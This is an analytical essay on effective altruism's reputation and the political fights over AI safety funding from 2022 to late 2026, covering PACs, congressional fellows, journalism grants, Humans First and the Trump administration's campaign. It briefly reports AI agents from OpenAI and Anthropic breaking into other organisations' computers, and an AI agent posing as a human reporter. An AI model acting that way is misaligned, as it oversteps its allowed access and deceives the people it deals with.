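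Reardon wants to reclaim the effective altruism name and rebuild groups that meet in person. He believes the field needs people who can work out for themselves what is worth doing, and that such people want to know how AI fits with the rest of their ideals. When he asks the most impressive people he knows how they started, most describe the classic route through Singer, 80,000 Hours and long arguments about philosophy. But people senior enough to impress him in 2026 mostly joined when there was hardly any other route, so the leaders of 2036 may instead describe starting with an AI safety fellowship.

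Readers' comments also suggested that the association with AI safety can hurt effective altruism. One said that half the potential audience thinks AI is the biggest thing happening and the other half thinks it is overhyped, so it's hard to run a course that suits both. A member who works on neither AI nor its risks said that people like them gain less from the movement's conferences than they did in 2022, and asked why they should stay if the movement has already decided that AI matters most. Brian Berkey told 34th Street Magazine that the turn to AI is terrible publicity for a movement that ought to appeal widely.

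David Manheim, commenting on hbesceli's post, would give up the name. He hopes that giving effectively will become so normal that nobody needs a word for it, and says it may not matter if people hate the movement while they raise money for the world's poor. Singer still defends effective altruism by name. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, complains that much of the movement has stayed silent under attack. Olvera also complains that people now know the movement for saying AI will kill everyone, when many members, even in AI safety, don't believe that.

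Members whom reporters meet at conferences seem less concerned with the label than their leaders are. At EA Global in New York in October 2025, which Levov attended, 41 people pledged to give away 10% of their income and 37 took a trial pledge, together about 8% of those present.

At the same event a year later, Shanil Wijesinghe, who works for a Canadian non-profit, told AFP that effective altruism is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, said he at first found the focus on AI "a little bit off-putting" but later decided he was wrong. Both men attended the conference, so their views don't represent those of people who were put off and stayed away.

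## Effective altruist funding as a political charge, 2022 to August 2026

From 2022 on, people who disliked AI safety policies increasingly argued against them by pointing to their funders. Effective altruists could not prevent this by dropping the name, because opponents could still trace the money.

### Carrick Flynn's campaign

In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's new 6th congressional district. A political action committee (PAC) called Protect Our Future spent more than $11 million to support him, much of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). Three weeks before the vote, OPB (2022), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported that no other congressional candidate had attracted half as much outside spending.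 Flynn came second to Andrea Salinas, with 13,052 votes to her 26,101, so the PAC had spent more than $840 for each vote he received.

Flynn grew up in Oregon but had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, and few local people had met him. MIT Technology Review reported that one constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds" and another took him for a Russian bot. He talked about economic growth and preparing for pandemics, while the front-runner promised better protection for workers and stronger gun laws.

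These voters objected to a stranger with a rich backer, and would probably have objected just as much if the backer had been an oil company. The money may even have helped Flynn, since a newcomer would probably have finished lower than second without it. But it gave opponents an easy story to tell about the movement, and FTX's collapse six months later made that story much worse.

### Fellows in Congress

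In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Fortune (2023), three senators leading work on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

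The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran one such programme. The Chronicle of Philanthropy says its purpose is to supply government with people who understand new technology. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, and Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows working in government. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican offices in Congress and six in Democratic ones, a split that would be unusual for a partisan operation.

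The funding was public, and Open Philanthropy's notice *Technology Policy Fellowship* invited applications for paid placements that could include congressional offices. But a voter reading a bill couldn't easily find out whether one of these fellows had worked on it. When the Examiner asked Senator Jim Banks's office whether its Horizon fellow had helped shape his bill on advanced chip exports, the office did not answer.

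Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funder. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets host offices direct the fellows' work. A funder can still influence policy without giving instructions, by choosing what kind of expert works on it. A public list of fellows, their funders and the bills they worked on would address most of Stretton's objection.

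Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, says Open Philanthropy disliked a series of critical Politico stories and hired more political communications staff around the time it became Coefficient Giving. This makes it a little more likely that its image played some part in the name change, though the funder gave other reasons.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. Opponents could easily present it as the effective altruism movement's work because Open Philanthropy had given the Center millions of dollars.

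Some venture capital firms, however, spread a rumour that the bill would send start-up founders to jail (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). This was the best-documented falsehood about the bill, and it had nothing to do with effective altruism. Founders who believed it had reason to oppose the bill whatever they thought of effective altruists. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. There is no good evidence that the movement's reputation influenced his decision.

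### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In 2023, critics thought effective altruist money was protecting AI companies from regulation. By 2025, allies of those companies were saying it was funding regulation that would cripple the companies.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, gave this second charge its best-known name in November 2025. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping organisations that warn about AI. She counts hundreds of them and traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Open Philanthropy was by far the largest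 donor.

These donors and their gifts are real. Weiss-Blatt's map also shows university labs, charities and blogs that use similar language, but it doesn't show that anyone coordinates them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks believed.

Sacks then inferred that the money had caused the distrust. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for that comparison to show that the money caused the gap. He would need to compare the United States with similar countries where these donors spent little, or track American opinion as the spending grew.

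Adelstein objected that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, whereas the billionaires talk about extinction. The objection is good but not decisive, because some of the donors' money also pays for journalism about everyday harms. The movement's obscurity doesn't refute Sacks either, since people can absorb a message without knowing who paid for it. AI safety groups do try to persuade the public, though nobody has measured how many people change their minds as a result. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who normally made videos about romance novels or climate change learned how to warn their audiences about rogue AI.

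Even if the donors had persuaded millions of people, those people could still be right. Health charities paid for campaigns that taught the public to fear cigarettes, and cigarettes do cause cancer. Adelstein likewise argued that rich people's belief in AI risk is no argument against it.

It is still reasonable to ask who paid for a claim when listeners can't check it themselves. If a laboratory funded by Moskovitz reports that an AI model gave out dangerous instructions, another laboratory can repeat the test, so the source of the money hardly matters. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way, so a legislator who hears one should want to know who employs the forecaster and whether forecasters with other employers agree.

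Open Philanthropy answered that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and believes the technology has enormous potential.

### The rival political groups

Both sides built political organisations for the 2026 elections. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums but must name their donors, while 501(c)(4) non-profits can campaign within limits without naming theirs.

| Group | What it wants | Largest known donors | Money by mid-2026 |
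|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One federal framework to override stricter state laws | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($50 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | $75.1 million raised, according to election filings |
| Public First Action | Safety rules and transparency | Anthropic ($20 million) | Over $80 million raised, by its own account |
| Innovation Council Action | Support for Trump's AI agenda | None public | $100 million, by its own account |
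| Guardrails Alliance | Strict safety rules and workers' rights | Technology workers | Nearly $400,000 in hand |

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In June, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record that Innovation Council Action had spent any of its $100 million on elections, and a video the group had posted on YouTube had 15 views.

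Either side can look less well funded, depending on the figures used. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had $31.5 million in cash at the end of June, while the three super PACs tied to Public First Action had about $2.1 million combined. But those super PACs can draw on Public First Action, their parent non-profit. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the non-profit had just announced that total, including $20 million from the previous ten days. The safety side had also spent more by then, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

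Much of that money went into one Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, who wanted stricter rules for AI companies, had $13.2 million in support from the Public First network, while Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million against him. Spitfire News reported that a co-founder of the data company Palantir helped pay for advertisements accusing Bores of profiting from his work there. Bores says he left Palantir over its work for the immigration authorities. He lost to Micah Lasher. The candidate with the bigger outside backer also lost in Oregon, but a single race can't show whether voters held the money against Bores.

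The industry's side discloses more, at least as measured by the share of money from identifiable donors. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* says Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025. Filings name the donors of about $75 million, or 60% of it. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $20 million from Anthropic and $12.9 million raised by the three super PACs. Even if all of that is counted, the public can identify the source of less than half of Public First Action's $80 million.

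Anthropic's role also makes it harder to describe effective altruists as fighting the AI industry. Anthropic sells AI itself, and critics suspect it of seeking rules that would help its business.

### The 80 journalists

On 14 May 2026 the New York Post's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists embedded* (2026) accused the movement of placing more than 80 reporters in major newsrooms to spread its philosophy. The article combined this charge of hidden influence with an older complaint about manners, repeating critics' description of effective altruists as "a calculating, smug nerd clique".

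The Post does not break down the figure of 80. It names three programmes that pay journalists. Only one, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, gets much of its money from funders close to the movement. According to the Post, George Soros largely funds the second, and the third belongs to the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The Post connects them to the movement by saying the Centre for Effective Altruism endorses them.

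Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Other years would add to that total of 23, but the Post probably also counted fellows from the other two programmes to reach 80. The word "embedded" also suggests secrecy, although Tarbell publishes its donors' names and the newsrooms know who pays the fellows.

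In late 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. One of those non-profits, the Future of Life Institute, helps to fund Tarbell. After OpenAI complained, NBC quietly added a disclosure of the connection. Tani notes that the company was upset about who had paid for the story, not about the reporting. NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start, but the omission didn't make the story false.

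Tarbell had already told both Tani and the Examiner that its donors have no say over coverage, and that fellows and their editors decide what to write. This is probably true, but donors can affect the news without editing articles. If newsrooms cut staff and somebody offers them free reporters to cover AI, readers will see more stories about AI. The Examiner found that safety and regulation were among the fellows' most frequent subjects, along with deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use. Some of the fellows' stories were favourable to AI.

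The blogger benthams, in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*, went through the article almost line by line. The post disputes, for instance, the newspaper's claim that the movement considers foreign aid inefficient, since effective altruists were among the loudest opponents of cuts to it. On the central charge, benthams replied that newsrooms also employ vegetarians, Mormons and Sikhs. The comparison fails because nobody pays a Sikh reporter's salary to get a newspaper to cover a subject Sikhs care about. One reader, who gives to effective charities, agreed that the article was terrible but said that ordinary people they knew had also called the movement cult-like. The reader blamed defensiveness and a habit of shaming people who do less good.

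### Humans First

In March 2026 a group called Humans First began holding town halls to demand more public control over AI. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser who helped arrange the rally before the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, led its conservative wing, and Alexander McCoy, a climate campaigner, led its progressive wing. Within weeks the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel called the group a fake grassroots movement that effective altruists had built to infiltrate the right, in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. Sacks shared the article in a post with over 21 million views and Elon Musk called it "troubling", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

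Schachtel was right about the origins of Humans First. Two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group in January, and the Center lent it money. Schachtel says that Coefficient Giving has given the Center more than $12 million. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Humans First had not repaid the loan by August and that Kremer would not say how large it was. Organisers told NBC News and Spitfire News about the Center's role when asked, but a group that campaigns against big money in politics ought to publish such a loan without being asked.

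Schachtel also claimed that the group existed to censor what AI systems may say. He inferred this from what he takes AI safety organisations to mean by "harm", and cited no document or statement from the group.

Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme who helped start Humans First, had been criticising AI for years. He told NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged." Kremer told Transformer that she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier. The Center for AI Safety denied that the movement had influenced it, and added that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". The center evidently wanted to distance itself from the name, despite having received over $10 million from the movement's largest funder.

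In April Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair, and its progressive wing began to split off. Kremer says the two sides simply needed to speak to their supporters differently, but according to Transformer, the charge of effective altruist backing played a significant part. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left. Effective altruism's reputation, or at least its opponents' use of it, helped break up a left-right coalition that AI safety advocates had wanted.

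Humans First drew real protesters to its events. In July more than 30 people protested against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Most knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The Center's money helped to create the organisation, but the residents already objected to the data centre.

Two parties to this dispute have interests of their own. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and by August Schachtel was a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which doesn't name its donors.

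### "Misanthropic altruism"

The essay "Misanthropic altruism", which Pirate Wires (2026) reprinted from the magazine Compact in July, attacks the donors' philosophy more than their secrecy. It begins with the idea that your daughter's smile means more to you than a stranger's. It says that effective altruists treat that preference as an evolutionary defect and that their utopia would dissolve America "in the name of humanity".

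The objection resembles Srinivasan's about friendship, but adds the nation to the ties that impartial people might betray. It also resembles how Everett's participants felt about the grandmother who bought mosquito nets. benthams had already responded in the movement's defense in May, when the Post made a similar claim, arguing that a person can think it good to fund effective charities without believing that a stranger's welfare matters exactly as much as her mother's. This is true of most members' giving but less true of the strictest utilitarians, whom the essay treats as typical.

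The essay says that six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave away $1.25 billion in 2025, and it offers this as evidence of the philosophy's power. That figure probably includes a lot of money for global health, which Coefficient Giving funds as well as AI safety.

Even if the essay is right that impartial altruism is a cold and mistaken creed, that wouldn't make rules for AI companies a bad idea. If the danger is real, a father who cares only about his own daughter still has good reason to want safe AI.

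### The same test for industry money

Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future, does not have to name its donors. A marketing agency working for it offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat, according to a Wired report that Pixel Envy quotes. The Wired reporter learned of the campaign because the agency pitched it to her.

Pixel Envy also criticises a New York Post column that quoted Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, on the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" without saying who funds his group. The column relied on a report by the Bull Moose Project, which has financial ties to a conservative institute that received $1 million from Trump. According to that report, donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion. That is far more than Sacks's $1 billion, so it presumably includes spending on malaria nets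 and other causes besides AI.

The column should have disclosed who pays Leamer, and NBC who pays Tarbell. But China may well be a serious competitor, and payment doesn't make that claim false in a video, just as it doesn't make a Tarbell fellow's article false.

In February, PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, received an email from a journalist called Michael Chen, who wanted a comment for an article about "anti-AI radicalism". PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* says that Chen is an AI agent and that an investigation by the outlet Model Republic apparently traced the ownership of his news site to OpenAI. PauseAI is not a neutral source, and the link to OpenAI is unproven. If the account is correct, the site hid both its funder and the fact that its reporter was not a real person, whereas Tarbell's fellows write under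 their own names.

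## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism, from September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old programmer at Anthropic, resigned in a thread on X, warning that AI companies were gambling with the survival of the species. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the thread had 173 million views by 25 September. Within days of the resignation, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. The administration's campaign against effective altruism began as a response to these warnings.

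### From a resignation to "Americanism"

Concern had been growing inside the companies, and more than 1,000 of their employees had endorsed a slower pace in July. After Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged every leading company to respond to a recent break-in by OpenAI's agents as if its own agents had done it. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects the reactions. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman also agreed, and later said that "pacing" did not mean stopping.

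On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not be taking over the world, and said, "The whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared such fears to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments, and wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China.

By the next day the chief technology officer's account at the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and the White House shared the post. Scribner reports that Emil Michael, who is both chief technology officer and the under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". On 17 September, Semafor's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the effort as casting effective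 altruists as the enemy.

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had already attacked effective altruism by name in February, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over limits on military use of the company's AI. He complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission", and Forlini and her co-author quote him alongside the September posts. Berger and Penna had made a similar complaint in 2013, that effective altruists claim the moral high ground without justification, but they were defending donors to a children's hospital. Hegseth was speaking for the Pentagon, an Anthropic customer that wanted fewer restrictions on the product.

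A majority of voters were worried about AI, and calling them hysterical would have been risky. Only 1–2% of adults can explain effective altruism, and most voters had never heard of it, so the administration could attack it at little political risk and shape the public's first impression of it. Forlini and her co-author think opponents of regulation were using the culture war to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. This was easier because the movement's members lean left and some have argued for open borders.

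But not everyone calling for a slowdown fit the description. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, though in March he had called the report that effective altruists built Humans First "troubling". Barack Obama wrote that voluntary standards set by a few companies would not be enough.

David Sacks made a more serious argument, which doesn't depend on effective altruism. He told Amodei and Altman that their companies set the pace, so they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that demanding their preferred rules first would look like blackmail. Vice President JD Vance said anyone building Frankenstein should stop before asking the government for regulation. This is a fair challenge to a company with a long lead, which can slow down and stay ahead. But when several companies are close together, one that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Sacks suggested that the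 companies agree among themselves, but an agreement would not bind companies that stayed out, and American competitors who agree to hold back a product may face antitrust lawsuits.

### The memo

A memo on effective altruism began circulating in the White House in the week of 21 September. Axios obtained the memo, and its article *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) identifies the memo's author only as a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House.

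The adviser portrays the movement as a fringe, cultish group that is out of touch with most Americans and "built the AI-doom pipeline". According to the memo's best-known passage, the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans.

The memo names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and calls their family and philanthropic ties "The Anthropic knot". The ties are real, but Dario Amodei's past work advising Open Philanthropy does not make him a founder of the movement, and he has told interviewers that he is not a member. The adviser also brings up abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", but Curi and Caputo point out that the memo does not directly connect any of these to Amodei.

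Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, had already made the adviser's charge about shrimp ten days before Axios reported on the memo. In his Free Press essay, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) asked why anyone with the movement's universal view of morality should put a single country or species first.

The memo recasts beliefs about equal or partial value as preferences. Some members hold each belief in the table, but few hold all of them.

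| The memo's charge | The belief behind it | Why the spending can look like the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners over citizens | A life counts equally in every country | Saving a life costs far less in poor countries |
| Shrimp over families | An animal's suffering counts for something | Farms hold so many shrimp that helping each one is cheap |
| Hypothetical people over the living | Future lives count as much as present ones | There could be vastly more of them |
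| Machine minds over Americans | AI systems might one day have interests | Hardly anyone works on the question |

Suppose a donor thinks sparing a shrimp some pain matters one ten-thousandth as much as doing the same for a person. If $1,000 spares a million shrimp, she counts that as equal to helping 100 people. She gives the money to the shrimp even though she values each one far less than a person, and a family that needed it might well object. So the memo misrepresents what members value but is closer to the truth about where some of their money goes. Shrimp can't receive much of it, though. By Jacobin's figures, Coefficient Giving had about $200 million of its $840 million left in 2025 for animals and everything else after funding global health and long-term risks, including AI.

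The charge of elitism has also changed. Early critics objected that effective altruists told other donors where to give. Sankar compares them to Lenin's "vanguard", a small group that claims special insight into the future and forces everyone else to comply. He has a point about how few people fund AI safety, but just as few run the AI companies. Palantir itself sells AI software. An objection to a handful of people deciding for everyone applies less to an elected legislature than to either group.

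Curi and Caputo found that, months before the memo existed, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president. White House officials advised against it because, one of them said, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. This is one of the few documented cases in which someone's image limited their access. But the official was talking about Amodei himself, and the company had already quarrelled with the administration over policy.

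The memo's appeal to loyalty may work better than the older complaints about tone. But Everett's participants thought a woman who helped strangers instead of a relative would make a better political leader, even though she seemed less loyal. Voters who find effective altruists cold might therefore still trust them on policy.

### Critics who did not work for Trump

Writers on the left also criticized effective altruism, but without siding with Trump. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) argued that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doom-mongering Trump complained about. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Gyauch-Lewis's accusation that effective altruists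 serve billionaires differs from the White House memo's accusation that they neglect Americans. A reader could agree with Gyauch-Lewis about billionaires and still want strict rules for AI companies.

Axios also quotes an anonymous Democratic donor who called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and its claims about AI safety "bullshit". The donor is a technology entrepreneur who has invested in an AI company, and one person's opinion is weak evidence of what Democrats think.

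The AI researcher Ben Goertzel criticized Coxon in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Goertzel says he took the resignation at face value until his son looked into it. He now describes Coxon as a long-time "doomer" who was already worried when he joined the industry and left when he chose to, with help from a network skilled at handling the media. If so, the resignation is weaker evidence that something inside Anthropic had newly alarmed him. But people with a settled belief can still report truthfully on what they see at work. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt, and by his account Coxon left two months before his shares in the company were due to vest, which makes it less likely that he was just seeking attention.

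At the end of October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the student-run Stanford Review, extended the charge to the whole public debate. It alleges that effective altruists made a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, working through political committees, charities and research groups. Organisations that share funders and goals often plan together, and political campaigns are always premeditated. The allegation would be more damaging if effective altruists had hidden the planning or lied about the risks.

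The most thoughtful of these critics was Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has known people in these circles for nearly 20 years and counts many as friends. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), published on 17 September, describes a wider "EA formation" that includes rationalist bloggers, AI safety researchers and parts of the AI industry. Rao thinks its aims are mostly good, but that its members are practised at expressing doubt in numbers and bad at doubting the framework that produces them. He argues that they can move from 80% confidence to 60%, but find it much harder to admit that another moral tradition, or someone's practical knowledge, might reveal something their framework can't represent.

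This explains the smug impression better than bad manners do. Someone who attaches a probability to every claim thinks he is being modest, but a listener whose objection has no place in the calculation feels ignored. Kalulu's crop-processing plant in Uganda, for example, had no record for a charity evaluator to measure. One weakness in Rao's argument is that he counts anyone whose thinking these ideas shaped, whether or not they are formal members. On that definition, almost anyone who worries about AI in probabilities belongs to the formation, which makes its influence look large and very hard to check. Legislators also have to decide how much risk to accept, even if they refuse to estimate it.

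### Who spread the backlash

Johnston, writing for the outlet Model Republic, tried to find out whether the attacks on X were spontaneous. His analysis had four steps:

1. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts critical of people who warn about AI.
2. He identified dozens of accounts that were promoting this message.
3. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and others criticised METR, a group that tests AI models, or argued that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary.
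4. He charted how often each account made each attack on each day.

Every line of attack existed before September, but each became much more common right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston attributes much of the posting to an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, such as the health blogger Mike Adams, and a few critics on the left who regard safety fears as industry hype.

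The analysis shows that people with a financial or political interest took part, but not how much of the backlash they produced. Johnston searched for accounts that pushed the message, which would turn up the industry's allies whether they wrote 5% of the hostile posts or 50%. The timing doesn't point to coordination either, because a thread with 173 million views can prompt thousands of unconnected people to post on the same day. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, but he did not analyze their accounts the same way. Model Republic is also a project of the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies.

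For a fairer test, researchers could take a random sample of all September posts about effective altruism and have coders sort them into for and against without seeing the authors' names. They could then look up each author's employer and funders and compare the two groups. This would still miss authors who don't disclose their funding.

The same outlet, Model Republic, later looked for such people. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November, Philip Dowdell concludes that over 80 influencers on X were probably paid to share mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention payment, but one was marked as an advertisement and named Build American AI, the non-profit arm of Leading the Future. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action. These campaigns had been running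 for more than a year, so they are better evidence of how the industry's allies work in general than of what set off the reaction in September.

### The replies

Effective altruism has no official spokesperson, and its defenders gave quite different answers.

On 20 October, Peter Singer criticized the administration in turn. He said its cuts to foreign aid had probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths, and wrote that the movement had done more for the world's poor and for animals than its attackers ever had. He may be right, but an outsider who already thinks effective altruists are smug will hear him comparing his side's moral record with everyone else's, which is what offended people about the movement in 2013.

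Singer also argued that events had proved the movement right about AI. Effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI systems might not do what people want, and agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic have since broken into other organisations' computers. These break-ins support the general warning but provide much less evidence about the chance of extinction. Singer adds that he is not a doomer.

On 8 October Abi Olvera, a former diplomat, wrote that people who put the odds of human extinction above 50% are a loud minority even within AI safety, and that most researchers she knows work on narrow problems such as computer chips and cybersecurity. Based on many conversations, she suspects that some of the loudest deliberately exaggerate the danger to make people act, and she thinks much of the field finds this dishonest. She also listed work that critics rarely mention, such as getting lead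 out of paint and helping to ban the pesticides most often used for suicide in poor farming countries.

Her reply makes the movement sound more sensible, but the public may not care much whether the figure is 50% or lower. During the September debate, two Anthropic researchers put the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years at 10%. The moderates' claim is still alarming, and the administration would presumably have attacked them for it too.

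Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism treated the attention as an opportunity. He told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now" and that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret, eNCA reports. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, said he was glad the movement had no leader, even though it meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told."

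Effective altruists got their best publicity from The Economist. According to Singer, its cover that October called effective altruism "this century's biggest idea". But "biggest" describes influence and doesn't necessarily mean the idea is good. Sankar had called the movement an "unseen force" behind the AI debate, so the magazine and the administration's allies at least agreed that it was powerful.

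### What the polls can show

Most polls in September found that Americans were worried about AI. The best-known figure comes from a survey for Politico, in which 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The polling firm Public First, which is separate from the campaign group Public First Action, conducted the survey.

*大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives the full breakdown. About 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one and 7% saw none. 48% wanted to pause the development of more advanced systems and 31% wanted to continue. But only 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries for the sake of safety, while 37% preferred to take the risk and keep the lead.

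Forlini and her co-author cite the 63% to suggest that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. The dates don't support this, because some respondents to Public First's online poll of 13 to 15 September answered before Trump called the fears a hoax and before the Pentagon posted its slogan. Showing growth would also require an earlier poll that asked the same question. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) more plausibly presents the result as following warnings from industry figures.

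Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Because the two polls asked different questions, the difference between Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show that concern rose over two weeks. Another 15% in Politico's poll saw a small risk of extinction, which a person can reasonably be concerned about. Including them brings Politico's figure to 78%, so the two polls may have found the same level of worry.

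Wording matters just as much in questions about China. Another poll that Hashim and colleagues cite found that 60% wanted to slow AI down to make it safe "even if that means China gets ahead of us", compared with the 43% who accepted falling behind in the Politico poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

There is some evidence of a real increase. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, which found that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than it had over the past year. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, also found growing concern.

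The increase doesn't show that the campaign backfired. Coxon's thread, Amodei's essay and weeks of news about AI agents breaking into computers all reached the public at about the same time, and any of them could have frightened people more than a Pentagon slogan did. Concern was also already rising when the administration attacked effective altruists, so it may have prompted the campaign rather than resulted from it.

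The campaign could have reduced worry even if worry rose overall. Suppose 50% of people were worried at the start of September, and the warnings alone would have raised that to 70%. If the campaign persuaded some people not to worry and the figure reached only 65%, pollsters would record a 15-point rise, even though the campaign had reduced worry by five points.

Republicans were the most likely to have listened to Trump, so any effect should be clearest among them. In the YouGov survey, 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 53% of Democrats. In the Politico poll a week earlier, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. This is consistent with Trump having reassured his supporters between the two polls. But "very serious" risks can include lost jobs and fake videos, which Republicans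 may have been less worried about all along. Pollsters could settle the question by showing the Pentagon's post to a random half of their Republican respondents before asking about AI.

### The elections

Some Republicans in close races ignored the president's position. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI", and Senator Susan Collins of Maine wanted to balance AI's promise against its risks. In Colorado, a political committee funded by Trump attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres.

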